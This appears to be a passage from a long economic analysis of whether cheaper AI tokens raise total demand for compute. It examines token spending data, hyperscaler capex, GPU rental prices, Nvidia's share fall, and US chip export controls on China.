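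Customers also lower the average price when they choose cheaper models. Walker's *The Current State of AI Tokenomics* reports that open models carried about 60 percent of OpenRouter's tokens by autumn 2026 but only 26 percent of spending. The average proprietary token thus cost about 4.3 times as much as the average open-model token. At those relative prices, raising open models' share of tokens from 30 percent, roughly its level in late 2025, to 60 percent would cut the average price by 30 percent even if no seller changed a price. Dividing growth in use by the fall in average price treats this fall as a cause of higher use, when it is partly a result of customers' choices.

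In the same data, elasticity was approaching 1, the level at which token spending stays flat as prices fall. Kedrosky (2026), in *Chart of the Day*, misreads it as falling "ever closer to zero". At zero, customers would buy no more tokens when the price fell, so spending would fall in proportion to the price.

### Ramp's flat autumn

In June 2026, Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, told Fortune (2026) that AI was "Jevons paradox in action". The figures Fortune cited seemed to support him, with token prices down more than 90 percent since 2023 and spending on language models doubled since late 2025. But these figures can't be combined into an elasticity, because the first covers about three years and the second about six months.

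By November, Eric Glyman, co-chief executive of Ramp, was arguing the opposite. "Over the last two months, Jevons paradox broke," he told Garry Tan of the start-up investor Y Combinator, according to Freedom Bunker's *It's Very Clear In The Data* (2026). He meant that cheaper tokens no longer led to more spending. He suggested that models had become good enough for much of what businesses want, but added that the change "may not be permanent".

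Growth in token spending by Ramp's customers slowed abruptly, from 42 percent in July to only 1.5 percent over August and September, while the number of tokens kept rising. In October, spending rose another 1.65 percent as the average price per million tokens fell 21 percent, according to Freedom Bunker's *First Jevons Broke, Now The Agents Are Missing* (2026). Token use must therefore have risen about 29 percent in October, which gives a ratio of about 1.07 between the logarithmic changes in use and price.

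The pause may already have ended. In the week to 15 November, spending was 12 percent higher than a month earlier and token use was 27 percent higher, a ratio of about 1.9. October's figure also depends on which day the month is counted from. UA.News' *Spending on AI tokens rose only 1.5% in August–September* gives a rise of 8.9 percent between 23 September and 23 October. Because the ratio moved from 1.07 to 1.9 in a few weeks, it can't be measuring a stable feature of demand.

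The top 1 percent of spenders account for about 80 percent of what Ramp's customers spend on OpenAI and Anthropic. In August, these companies cut spending per employee by almost a tenth, from $7,976 to $7,205, but by October it had reached a record $10,199. Spending kept growing at the median company, which spends $12 to $15 per employee each month. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* offers a harmless explanation for the August drop, that many engineers were on holiday. But Ramp's economists gave more weight to falling prices, and worried that growth in volume might not make up for them.

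Companies were also choosing cheaper models. Frontier models' share of use fell from about 53 percent in early August to 45 percent in September, according to Ramp data reported in Fortune (2026).

Budgets may explain why the ratio settled near 1. UA.News reports Kharazian's observation that companies now set spending limits for their employees. A team that spends a fixed budget of $10,000 a month buys twice as many tokens when the price halves, so its elasticity is 1 however much AI it needs. If many companies are in this position, flat spending reflects the budgets their finance departments approved at the start of the year. Managers will revise limits that are too low or too high. Ramp's *The tokenmaxxing comedown* reports that Uber used up its 2026 AI budget in four months and that its president then questioned whether the money was well spent. A team that can show large returns would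 presumably get a bigger budget when prices fall, which would push the long-run elasticity above 1.

### Anthropic's revenue

Anthropic's share prospectus, published before the company went public on 19 November 2026, seems to show the opposite. Revenue rose 13.6-fold to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Tunguz (2026), *Will AI Deflate Like Lightbulbs or Compound Like Copper?*. About 80 percent of that, $13.1 billion, came from customers who pay by use, so most of it was spending on tokens.

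The prospectus covers only January to June, however, so it is not evidence for or against the slowdown on Ramp, where the flat months began in August and spending on Anthropic's tokens fell 13 percent in September. Both sources show the earlier boom. Ramp customers' average monthly token spending rose 13-fold between January 2025 and January 2026. Ramp's data are also incomplete, because, as Tunguz notes, corporate card data leave out direct contracts and purchases through cloud marketplaces, where Anthropic earns nearly half its revenue.

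Tunguz argues that Anthropic's sales imply an elasticity well above 1. Quarterly sales growth rose from 48 to 132 percent when the company released Opus 4.5 in November 2025, a model that cost customers less per completed task. YipitData estimates the accompanying price cut at 67 percent. But Opus 4.5 was also a new model, and Anthropic was gaining customers quickly at the time. Between October 2025 and October 2026, the share of Ramp's customers paying Anthropic rose from 16.6 to 44.8 percent, while OpenAI's share stayed at 40.6 percent.

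Existing customers were the main source of the revenue. Tunguz also cites a net revenue retention of 900 percent, which means that these customers were spending nine times as much as a year earlier. If that figure covers the same period as the 13.6-fold growth, they brought in about two-thirds of revenue. They may have moved some of this extra spending from rivals. Demirer and colleagues found that most companies using several models send over 90 percent of their tokens to one of them, so a company that changes its main model can move nearly all of its spending at once.

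The elasticities in Tunguz's post are unreliable for a more basic reason, which is that the numbers behind them are inconsistent. Tunguz gives 4.3 for Ramp, based on an 11.1-fold rise in tokens, a 4.7-fold rise in spending and a 43 percent fall in price. If spending is tokens multiplied by price, the price must have fallen by about 58 percent, which lowers the ratio to 2.8. Tunguz's figure of 6.8 for OpenRouter has the same problem, since the stated multiples of 50 for tokens and 21 for spending give about 4.5. Even the corrected ratios, like OpenRouter's own, attribute all growth to price.

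Whether flat token spending means flat demand for chips depends on why prices fell. UA.News reports that OpenAI halved the prices of two models in September and that Anthropic also made large cuts, which Kharazian attributed to competition. If October's 21 percent price fall came entirely from thinner margins, and customers' requests stayed similar, Ramp's customers used about 29 percent more compute that month. If it came entirely from efficiency, and the price of compute stayed the same, they used less than 2 percent more. Investors in AI developers would see the same disappointing revenue in both cases, but chipmakers would have reason for disappointment only in the second.

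## What spending on chips and data centres shows since DeepSeek

Nvidia's quarterly data-centre revenue tripled in the 21 months after the DeepSeek sell-off. It was $35.6 billion in the quarter that ended on 26 January 2025, the day before the sell-off. On 17 November 2026, Nvidia announced $107.6 billion for the quarter that ended on 25 October, 110 percent more than a year earlier. This growth was contrary to what many of the investors who sold had expected, but it doesn't establish a Jevons effect on its own.

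### Capex and chip sales

A few large cloud companies, known as hyperscalers, buy most of the world's AI chips. Their capital expenditure (capex), or spending on long-lived assets such as chips and buildings, is therefore the broadest record of the data-centre build-out.

| | Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together |
|---|---|
| Spent in 2024 | About $250 billion |
| Spent in 2025 | About $410 billion |
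| Planned for 2026, as of January | More than $640 billion |
| Planned for 2026, after first-quarter results | About $725 billion |
| Planned for 2026, as of July | $720–745 billion |
| Planned for 2026, as of October | $720–740 billion |

The 2025 total comes from Westenberg (2026), and the spring figure from press counts. The other plans come from Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026), whose figures also imply the 2024 total. In October, Microsoft cut its plan by $5 billion because outside companies were late in delivering capacity, and Meta raised the lower end of its range, so the small reduction that month does not point to weaker demand. In the third quarter of 2026 the four companies spent just over $210 billion, 84 percent more than a year earlier. Other counts run a few percent lower, probably because they leave out leased equipment.

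These figures are in dollars, and compute may have grown faster or slower than spending. New chips do more work per dollar, so a given budget buys more compute each year, but components have also become more expensive. *The Great GPU Shortage*, a 2026 report by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, projected that contract prices for two common kinds of memory would reach about four and five times their year-earlier levels in the first quarter of 2026. Server makers then raised their prices by more than the extra cost of the memory. Part of the growth in capex therefore paid for the same hardware at a higher price.

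Nvidia's revenue mostly overlaps with this spending, since a cloud company's purchases from Nvidia are part of its capex. Nvidia's sales to hyperscalers rose 71 percent over the year to $60.1 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). Sales to everyone else nearly tripled to $47.5 billion. These buyers include neoclouds, smaller firms that specialise in renting out AI chips and rely far more on borrowed money than hyperscalers do.

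### Which plans came before the sell-off

The largest companies raised their spending after DeepSeek, and people who credit cheaper AI with the build-out often cite this. But several of the largest plans were already public on 27 January 2025.

| Date in 2025 | Who announced it | Plan |
|---|---|---|
| 3 January | Microsoft | About $80 billion for AI data centres in the financial year to June 2025 |
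| 21 January | OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and MGX (the Stargate project) | $500 billion over four years, $100 billion of it immediately |
| 24 January | Meta | $60–65 billion of capex in 2025 |
| 4 February | Alphabet | About $75 billion of capex in 2025 |
| 6 February | Amazon | About $100 billion of capex in 2025 |

Stargate and Meta's plan came within days of R1's release, but they can hardly have been responses to it. Projects of this size need months of negotiation over land, electricity and chips, and OpenAI said that building in Texas was already under way when it announced Stargate. Alphabet and Amazon published their plans within two weeks of the sell-off, before cheaper models could have had much effect on use. Their announcements show that DeepSeek did not persuade them to cut back. They may have expected a Jevons effect, or thought DeepSeek irrelevant to their customers' needs.

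The four large companies' plans added up to about $320 billion. They spent about $410 billion on capex in 2025, at most about $90 billion more than they had announced by early February. The comparison is rough because Microsoft's financial year ends in June. The much larger increase for 2026 came long enough after DeepSeek for cheaper AI to have contributed, but several other things had also changed by then.

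### Other reasons to buy chips

Better models can raise demand without any fall in price. If they do, demand for chips should jump when a new model appears, even if it costs more than its predecessor. Tunguz found that the hourly rent for Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell chip, rose from $2.31 in early March 2026 to $4.95 six weeks later. Every major model release since September 2025 had come just before or during a jump in B200 rents. This is weak evidence on its own, because developers release models so often that many jumps would fall near a release by chance. The prices of the best models are stronger evidence. In August, Tunguz (2026) reported that Anthropic charged $50 per million output tokens for Fable 5, twice its price for Opus 5, while cloud companies were saying that they could not meet demand. A Jevons effect starts from a lower price, so it can't explain why customers moved to a more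 expensive model.

Competition in training gives developers a reason to buy chips whether or not their customers use more AI. A developer in a race is likely to raise its budget when a rival does and to keep spending when its own revenue slows. The second pattern appeared to some extent in October 2026. *Big Tech’s US$750 billion AI bet collides with slowing growth* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that Alphabet's advertising sales grew at their slowest pace in five quarters and Amazon's shopping and advertising businesses slowed, yet neither company reduced its capex plan. But Google's cloud sales more than doubled over the same year, so a company that ignored the race might have kept its plan too. Competition is also hard to separate from the performance effect, in which an efficiency gain makes a bigger training run worthwhile. To tell them apart, researchers would have to find budgets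 that rose after a rival's announcement when no new technique had appeared.

A third possibility is that companies are building for revenue they expect later. Capex should then follow forecasts and signed orders, and chips would stand idle if the forecasts turned out too high. Andy Jassy, the chief executive of Amazon, said in July 2026 that the company would be short of capacity throughout 2026 and probably 2027, and called the demand it already had for 2028 "striking". In *Jevons Paradox in AI*, Dubach (2026) doubts that cheaper tokens will produce the necessary revenue, because token prices have been falling about as fast as volumes have grown. Dubach thinks the revenue will have to come from what companies now spend on labour. If so, the build-out depends on AI doing new kinds of work, and its size can't be used to measure how much customers have responded to lower prices so far.

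If easy finance were driving capex, spending would depend on interest rates and lenders' confidence. In the first nine months of 2025, the four companies' operating cash flow exceeded their capex by $144 billion. In the same months of 2026, the gap was $1.3 billion, according to *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım* (2026). The four companies and Oracle sold $218 billion of bonds over those nine months, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026). In the third quarter, free cash flow, the cash left after capex, was negative at Amazon, Alphabet and Meta. Their combined total was minus $45 billion, compared with plus $36 billion a year earlier, according to Financial Times calculations reported in Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*.

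If finance explains much of the spending, weak borrowers should cut back first when credit tightens, even while customers still want chips. Credit may be starting to tighten. By late November 2026, CoreWeave, the best-known neocloud, had bonds yielding about 18 percent, and Nvidia had reduced its financial commitments to neoclouds from $36 billion to $32 billion, according to *The Pump Before the Dump* (Waters, 2026). If neocloud orders fell while rents for existing chips stayed high, that would mean financing, not demand for compute, was limiting spending.

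### The rent of an old chip

Chip rents are better evidence of demand for compute than capex is. Companies set capex using forecasts, often a year or more before the chips start work, and some of the money goes on land and buildings. Customers who rent chips want compute now. An old chip also stays the same from year to year, so a change in its rent can't reflect better quality.

Old chips normally become cheaper to rent as better ones arrive. Suppose a new chip does three times the work of an old one and rents for $6 an hour. A customer who can get the new chip should pay no more than $2 an hour for the old one. If the old chip rents for $3, some customers can't get enough new chips, or have work that new chips don't suit.

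The H100, which Nvidia introduced in 2022, has the longest price record. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* gives the price range for the middle half of one-year contracts, and the table shows the midpoint of each range.

| Period | Rent of an H100, dollars per hour |
|---|---|
| Second half of 2023 | 2.98 |
| First quarter of 2024 | 2.80 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 2.00 |
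| First half of 2025 | 1.95 |
| October 2025 | 1.70 |
| January 2026 | 1.78 |
| March 2026 | 2.35 |
| April 2026 | 2.40 |

DeepSeek published its methods, so any developer could copy them. If spare chips were scarce and demand was elastic, chip rents should have risen as the methods spread. Instead they fell by about 13 percent between early 2025 and October. This doesn't rule out a Jevons effect, because Nvidia was also delivering large numbers of Blackwell chips, which would have lowered rents for older chips anyway. Brannin McBee, a co-founder of CoreWeave, recalled a steadier year, when the company's prices for H100-generation chips stayed within about 10 percent and its prices for the older A100 generation rose (PC Gamer). Neither account includes a surge in 2025 that could be attributed to DeepSeek.

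Rents for Nvidia's chips surged in early 2026 and kept rising. By October, H100 rents were 35 percent higher than in January, and rents for the H200, a version with more memory, were up 160 percent, according to data from the compute exchange Ornn in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said in November that customers renewing long rentals of H100-generation chips were paying up to twice their original rate (Observer's *Even Nvidia's Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang's Rubin Chips* (2026)). Her figure is a maximum, and Nvidia benefits when people believe that its chips keep their value. By another measure, cited by Tunguz, neocloud rents rose 48 percent over the year to November.

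The level of rents is harder to establish than their direction. In mid-October an H100 rented for $2.74 an hour in completed transactions and was advertised at $3.53 (EconoTimes, *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour*, 2026). SemiAnalysis warns that advertised prices can stay the same for months while providers sell out, and that most rentals are private contracts of six months or longer.

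### What else can raise rents

Scarce compute is not necessarily the result of efficient models. In the earlier derivation, setting demand for compute equal to supply gives its price as

c = (k · A^(e−1) / s)^(1/(e+h))

where A is compute efficiency, e the price elasticity of demand, k everything else that affects demand, s the scale of supply and h the elasticity of supply. A Jevons effect raises c through A, but only if e is above 1. Rents also rise if k grows, because of better models or a training race, or if s is smaller than it would otherwise have been.

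SemiAnalysis reports that some neoclouds delayed or abandoned new data centres when memory and server prices jumped in January 2026, because they no longer expected an adequate return. Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit* gives power constraints as one reason CoreWeave could sign contracts running into 2029 for its A100 chips. A data centre that can't get more power can't always install the latest chips, so it keeps making money from the old ones.

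Small shortages can raise rents sharply. If supply is a fifth lower than it would have been, the supply elasticity h is zero, and demand is inelastic, with e at 0.7, the formula gives a rise in rents of about 38 percent, the same as the actual rise between October 2025 and March 2026. If demand is elastic, with e at 1.5, the same shortage raises rents by only 16 percent, because customers cut back more. A steep rise in rents after a shortage is therefore, if anything, a sign that demand is inelastic, and efficiency gains save compute when demand is inelastic.

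SemiAnalysis calls the demand behind the surge "relatively inelastic (for now)". It estimates that AI tools are worth five to ten times what they cost, so rents could rise a long way before users cut back. Inelastic demand is a good reason to expect high rents, but it weakens the Jevons argument, because customers who would hardly reduce their use if compute became more expensive may hardly increase it if compute became cheaper. The argument could still hold if many potential customers are waiting for lower prices, since existing users' tolerance of high prices is little evidence of how potential customers would respond to lower ones.

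### Flat token spending and rising rents

In autumn 2026, businesses' token spending on Ramp and OpenRouter grew slowly or not at all relative to token volumes, while rents and capex stayed far above their level a year before. The figures look contradictory only if token spending is a measure of compute. What customers pay for tokens covers two things:

token spending = rent × chip-hours + margin

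Margin here includes profit, salaries and all other costs except compute. If token spending is flat and rents rise, customers' requests must be using fewer chip-hours, the margin must be shrinking, or both.

Suppose a developer sells $100 of tokens and spends $50 of that on compute. It cuts its price by 20 percent and customers buy 25 percent more tokens, so its revenue stays at $100. If the price of renting compute also rises by 30 percent, the developer's compute bill depends on how much compute each token now needs.

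| Compute per token | Chip-hours used | Compute cost | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Up 25% | $81 | $19 |
| Down 20% | Unchanged | $65 | $35 |
| Down 50% | Down 38% | $41 | $59 |

Token spending is $100 in all three cases, but these customers add to the demand for chips only in the first. In the last case they need fewer chips, so the rise in rents must have another cause.

Kress said token prices had fallen nearly 60 percent since May. A company selling tokens from a rented chip would have to sell about 2.5 times as many per hour to keep the same revenue, and about 3.75 times as many to keep the same percentage margin if its rent had also risen by half. Caching and smaller models can provide much of that increase. Developers don't publish enough about their costs to show how much any remaining shortfall reduced their margins. Many also pay rents set years ago, so higher market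 rents reduce their margins only as those contracts end.

The two platforms also cover only part of the demand for chips, because they record businesses and developers who pay by the token. A subscriber on a monthly fee can use twice as much compute without paying more, and Google's AI answers in search earn advertising revenue, not token sales. Meta told investors in October that Muse, its new AI agent app, needed a great deal of computing. By Dubach's figures, OpenRouter's traffic reached 128 trillion tokens a week, or about 550 trillion a month. Google alone had processed 3.2 quadrillion in May, almost six times as many. Compute per token may differ greatly between the two, but the counts give a sense of how much activity lies outside OpenRouter.

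Training and research use even more chips, and token sales don't pay for them directly. AI developers sign four- or five-year leases for clusters drawing 50 or 100 megawatts. SemiAnalysis says these leases make up a very large part of the neocloud market. CoreWeave had contracts worth $132.5 billion at the end of September, about nine years of revenue at its third-quarter rate (CoreWeave 2026). Customers with such contracts can't easily cut their payments when token sales are slow for a month. If metered business use accounted for a fifth of chip use and stopped growing while all other use grew by half, total chip use would still rise by 40 percent.

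Long contracts also delay the effect of any slowdown on capital spending. Companies had already ordered most of the chips that Nvidia delivered in the autumn when token spending flattened in August, so capital spending could keep rising well into 2027 even if demand had already weakened. According to LaC News24, Bank of America expects hyperscalers to spend up to $1,163 billion that year.

Rents for new chips respond faster, and a first possible sign of change appeared at the end of November. Waters cites a SemiAnalysis report of 25 November that SpaceX, which rents out capacity in its own data centres, had cut its prices for Blackwell chips by up to 35 percent. Benzinga's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Slashes Nvidia Blackwell GPU Rental Rates* (2026) adds that Anthropic might not renew a deal for H200 chips. Waters takes the discount as a sign that the shortage was ending, since sellers don't discount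 a product in short supply. But one seller's discount may have causes specific to that seller, and new supply can lower rents while total use keeps growing. Similar cuts on one-year contracts across many providers would be much stronger evidence, especially if chips also stood idle.

### The fall in AI shares

Share prices fell before rents turned. Between 6 October and 20 November 2026, Nvidia's shares fell 47.5 percent, the Nasdaq index 17.9 percent and the S&P 500 11.6 percent, according to *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff* (Bomey, 2026). The Nvidia figure agrees with other published prices. *Nvidia Stock Plunges Nearly 8% in Steepest Drop Since April 2025* (IBTimes Australia, 2026) gives a record close of $239.24 on 6 October, and later coverage gives a low of $124.50 on 20 November. With about 24 billion shares, Nvidia lost roughly $2.7 trillion in value,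 more than four times its loss on the day of the DeepSeek sell-off.

Much of the fall in Nvidia's shares had little to do with how much compute people were using. When the shares dropped almost 8 percent on 5 November, reportedly no customer had cancelled an order. *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (Stanciuc, 2026) links that week's losses to midterm elections in which American voters backed limits on data centres. Such limits would reduce Nvidia's future sales, but they would also make existing chips scarcer and raise the price of renting them. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, left on 12 November. When the board reinstated him on 23 November, the shares rose 31.5 percent in a day, although the number of chips in use was about the same before and after. The rise added nearly $1 trillion to the company's market value, much of which it soon lost (IBTimes Australia's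 *Nvidia Stock Plunges More Than 7% As AI Sell-Off Deepens*).

A share price is a valuation of all the profits a company may make in future, so small changes in expectations can move it a long way. In the simplest formula, a company whose profits grow at a steady rate g is worth

value = next year's profit / (r − g)

where r is the annual return that investors require. If r is 10 percent and g is 7 percent, the company is worth about 33 times its profit. If r rises to 12.7 percent because interest rates are higher or the future looks riskier, the value falls by 47 percent, though the company sells exactly as many chips as before. Expected margins matter as well. Nvidia could ship more compute each year and still be worth less if Google's chips forced it to lower its prices.

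Share prices can later affect how much compute gets built, because they affect how easily companies can raise money. Alphabet planned to raise $85 billion by selling securities and Meta $95 billion, according to Finance.ua, and neoclouds need outside money far more than either. If investors stay wary, some data centres will never open, which would reduce chip orders and keep rents for existing chips higher than they would otherwise be.

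## Whether rising demand strengthens export controls

The United States restricts chip sales to China to keep Chinese AI developers behind American ones. Rising demand makes chips more expensive, but it strengthens this policy only if each chip Chinese developers can't buy sets them back more than it used to, and they have no good substitute for it. The Jevons argument is relevant only to the first condition.

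### The dispute over DeepSeek

Two days after the sell-off of 27 January 2025, Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that the controls may be speeding up Chinese progress. Chinese engineers can't solve problems by adding more chips, as American engineers can, so they look for methods that need fewer. Economists call this induced innovation, in which a shortage of an input steers research towards using less of it. Brookings added that China will eventually make leading chips of its own and will then have both the chips and the methods. Meanwhile, Chinese companies get around the controls through a black market and overseas data centres, and American chipmakers lose sales.

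A week later, *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), from the American policy research organisation RAND, argued for tighter controls. RAND pointed out that compute efficiency had been rising quickly for 12 years, starting long before anyone restricted chips. American companies with hundreds of thousands of chips would also gain from DeepSeek's methods, through the performance effect. RAND also noted that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had named "the embargo on high-end chips" as the company's main constraint.

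RAND gave several reasons to doubt that a scarcity of chips improves research. Developers who are short of chips can run fewer experiments, so they discover less. RAND also argued that if scarcity produced better research, small start-ups would lead the field. The start-up argument is weak because start-ups also lack money and staff, whereas Brookings had in mind capable, well-funded engineers who lack only chips. RAND's point about timing is stronger. DeepSeek had bought 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips before the controls began, and it trained V3 on permitted H800s, which RAND considers a match for the banned H100. V3 is therefore poor evidence about how scarcity affects engineers, and poor evidence that controls fail even when they restrict access to powerful chips.

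Amodei went further than RAND. He expected that building AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would take millions of chips and tens of billions of dollars, and thought it would most likely happen in 2026 or 2027. If China couldn't get millions of chips, he argued, only the United States and its allies would have such AI, at least for a time. He denied that the controls were the main cause of DeepSeek's innovations, because DeepSeek had perhaps a third to a half as many chips as a major American developer. Amodei's company competes with Chinese developers and would benefit from controls on them, although that doesn't make his reasoning wrong.

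*Silent Saboteurs*, an early 2025 analysis by the American research firm Rhodium Group, says the controls are based on the assumption that a country needs massive deployments of the latest hardware to compete at the frontier of AI. Like Amodei, Rhodium Group expects developers to put efficiency gains into bigger models, so it thinks the assumption still holds after DeepSeek. But it also thinks DeepSeek removed a barrier to the spread of capable open models. Both judgments can be right because they concern different kinds of advantage.

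### Two countries with unequal compute

Suppose a stronger country has 10 units of compute and a weaker one has 1. Each country's AI output is its compute multiplied by its compute efficiency, which starts at 1. A new method then raises compute efficiency tenfold.

| Case | Output of the stronger country | Output of the weaker country | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the gain | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Both countries gain tenfold | 100 | 10 | 10 |
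| Only the weaker country gains | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Only the stronger country gains | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| Both gain, and the weaker country doubles its compute | 100 | 20 | 5 |
| Both gain, and the weaker country loses half its compute | 100 | 5 | 20 |

When both countries gain equally in efficiency, the one with more compute keeps its tenfold lead, but the other can now do everything the leader could do before. Whether the controls are still effective depends on what the country with less compute wants to do.

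Some kinds of advantage depend on relative scale. If both countries sell AI services to the world and customers buy everything they offer, the weaker country has about 9 percent of the market both before and after a tenfold efficiency gain. If one unit of output runs 1,000 agents, the stronger country goes from 10,000 agents to 100,000 and the weaker one from 1,000 to 10,000, so the gap widens from 9,000 agents to 90,000. The stronger country also keeps its lead in research if research speed depends on how many experiments a laboratory can run. Even if speed grows only with the square root of output, the stronger country remains about 3.2 times as fast.

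Other aims need a fixed amount of capability. Suppose a government wants a system that takes 8 units of output to build and run. Before the efficiency gain, only the stronger country could have it. Afterwards, the weaker country can have it too, with a fifth of its compute left over. The stronger country could now build twelve such systems, but the weaker country would still have one.

None of this depends on the price elasticity of demand. The ratio stays at 10 whether the world's total demand for compute triples or halves, so supporters of the controls don't need a Jevons effect to argue that a relative advantage persists after an efficiency gain. A Jevons effect also wouldn't help them keep a restricted country from reaching a fixed level of capability.

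### How much time the controls buy

The model also gives the delay that a lead in compute creates. Let R be the ratio between the two countries' output, and suppose that output in both grows by a factor of G each year. The weaker country then reaches the stronger one's present level after

ln R / ln G

years. With a ratio of 10 and Epoch AI's estimate that efficiency improves threefold a year, the delay is about 2.1 years if neither country adds chips. If output grows tenfold a year, because both also buy more chips, the delay is one year. Faster progress leaves the ratio alone but shortens the delay, so a fixed lead in chips buys less time as efficiency improves faster.

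For some time, Chinese developers have been only about six months behind American ones, according to Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard*. If output grows threefold a year, a six-month lag corresponds to a ratio of only 1.7 between American and Chinese output, and if it grows tenfold, 3.2. Yet China's technology giants were spending about $139 billion on AI, according to Stan (2026), in *China's AI financing gap*, while the four largest American spenders planned to spend more than $700 billion on capex in 2026, about five times as much. The chips available to Chinese buyers are also worse.

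Skilled engineering may explain why the delay is so short, but Chinese developers have also had other help. Anthropic said in September 2026 that it had linked nearly 200 million exchanges with its models to suspected distillation by developers including Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.ai. Moonshot has rejected suggestions that its Kimi K3 model's performance relied on distillation. Many Chinese developers also use American chips that the controls were supposed to keep from them. The six-month delay therefore doesn't measure how far a country could get with efficient methods alone if it really lost access to advanced chips.

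### When methods or chips do not spread evenly

Brookings' argument becomes more precise in this framework. Suppose that controls cut a country's compute by a factor of d, and that the shortage leads its engineers to methods a times as efficient as those they would otherwise have found. The country's output changes by a factor of

a / d

If export controls leave a country with a quarter of the chips it would otherwise have had, its engineers must find an extra fourfold efficiency gain to match the output it would have had without the controls. An extra twofold gain would bring it to half that output, and a sixfold gain to one and a half times that output. In the sixfold case, the controls would have backfired by making the country more capable.

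The controls would still have held the country back relative to its rival if the rival copied the methods. The stronger country's output would also rise sixfold, and its lead would be four times as large as without the controls. The weaker country gains on its rival from scarcity only if it keeps its methods secret, and Chinese developers have mostly published theirs. American developers publish much less, so it is at least as plausible that only the stronger country gains as that only the weaker one does.

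Z.ai provides a more recent test. In late November 2026, it released GLM-5.4, a model with 750 billion parameters, and claimed that a new design let it match models with 2 to 3 trillion, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. If the claim is right, the design cuts the number of parameters needed by a factor of roughly three to four, although the saving in compute could be larger or smaller. Z.ai was also behind schedule on GLM-5.5, a model of about 3 trillion parameters, which the new American rules threatened to delay into 2027. Scarcity may have encouraged the efficient design, but Z.ai still wanted the larger model and would presumably use the same design for it.

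### What Chinese developers say they lack

By late 2026, several Chinese companies described compute as their main limit. In November, DeepSeek began restricting free users of its chatbot, citing "insufficient computing power" (Yicai Global's *DeepSeek Sets New Limits for Free Users Due to Insufficient Computing Power* (2026)). Some users reached the daily limit in less than two hours. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said compute would stay scarce for two more years. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the next version of the company's Hunyuan model would take longer because Tencent could not rent or build enough capacity (Eastmoney's *算力告急！腾讯、阿里、字节、DeepSeek密集出招* (2026)).

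Executives may blame a shortage of chips when a model is late for other reasons, so companies' actions are better evidence. Eastmoney also reports that Tencent decided to close some loss-making businesses to free up money for next year's chips. It had already spent 166.1 billion yuan on capital expenditure in nine months, close to its total for the previous three years.

Over the same period, weekly use of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash model on OpenRouter rose nearly fourfold, from 15.8 trillion tokens in mid-September to 59.2 trillion in the week to 15 November, 冀 (2026) reported in *调用量冲上全球第一，DeepSeek开始对免费用户“限额”了*. The rise in tokens doesn't measure Chinese compute, because companies elsewhere can host DeepSeek's open models on their own chips.

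The rationing of the free chatbot is weaker evidence of scarcity than it seems, because DeepSeek offered chatbot users no paid plan, and a free service can run out of capacity even if nobody would pay much for it. DeepSeek does charge developers by the token. Leaked minutes of a July investor meeting are better evidence of how much compute is worth in China. Liang Wenfeng told investors that a batch of Nvidia servers paid for itself in about ten months, and that DeepSeek would therefore buy as many chips as its funds allowed, according to HK01's *黃仁勳辭職風波加劇不確定性 中國AI大模型迎至暗時刻？*. Such high returns suggest that chips are scarce, since companies would otherwise keep buying them until the returns fell. However, Liang was raising money at the time and had a reason to make the investment sound attractive.

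He also suggested that money is a second limit, saying, according to Stan, "We simply can't afford to train the largest models." HK01 cites an Epoch AI estimate that six leading Chinese companies together had only about a tenth of the AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. Chinese companies would thus have less compute than American ones even without controls. If China could afford only 2 units of compute to America's 10, and controls cut that to 1, the controls would double the American lead from fivefold to tenfold.

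A method that halves the cost of serving customers frees cash. A company limited by money can spend that cash on more chips, but a company limited by export controls can't, and has to work with the chips it has.

### Rented, smuggled and refused chips

Chinese companies have relied on American chips that never legally entered the country. Hindustan Times cites estimates by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think-tank, that China gets nearly a quarter of its AI compute through remote access to data centres abroad and a further fifth from smuggled chips. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* describes a study that found numerical patterns in leading Chinese open models suggesting that developers trained them on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States bars from export to China.

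Amodei had expected smuggling to stay small because smugglers can hide $1 billion of trade but would struggle to hide even $10 billion. If the Institute for Progress is right about the smuggled fifth, the trade has probably passed $1 billion. In the model, a weaker country that lost both its rented and its smuggled chips would keep about 55 percent of its compute, and the stronger country's advantage would rise from 10 times as much compute to about 18 times. Better enforcement can therefore change the balance about as much as a large difference in efficiency.

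In November 2026, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule to stop companies from getting around the controls "through remote computing arrangements involving data centers in third countries" (BIS (2026)). Since 19 November, exporters have needed a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre abroad that gives a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China more than a set amount of computing performance. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives the limit as 12 million units of "total processing performance", the measure used in American export rules, or roughly the performance of 750 H100s.

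The limit restricts scale far more than it restricts access to any fixed level of capability. If RAND is right that an H100 matches an H800, 750 H100s could supply the 2.788 million chip-hours of V3's final training run in about five months. If efficiency has since improved threefold a year, two years of progress would cut that to about 17 days. A Chinese company could therefore match V3 while staying under the limit, but it could not match the American frontier.

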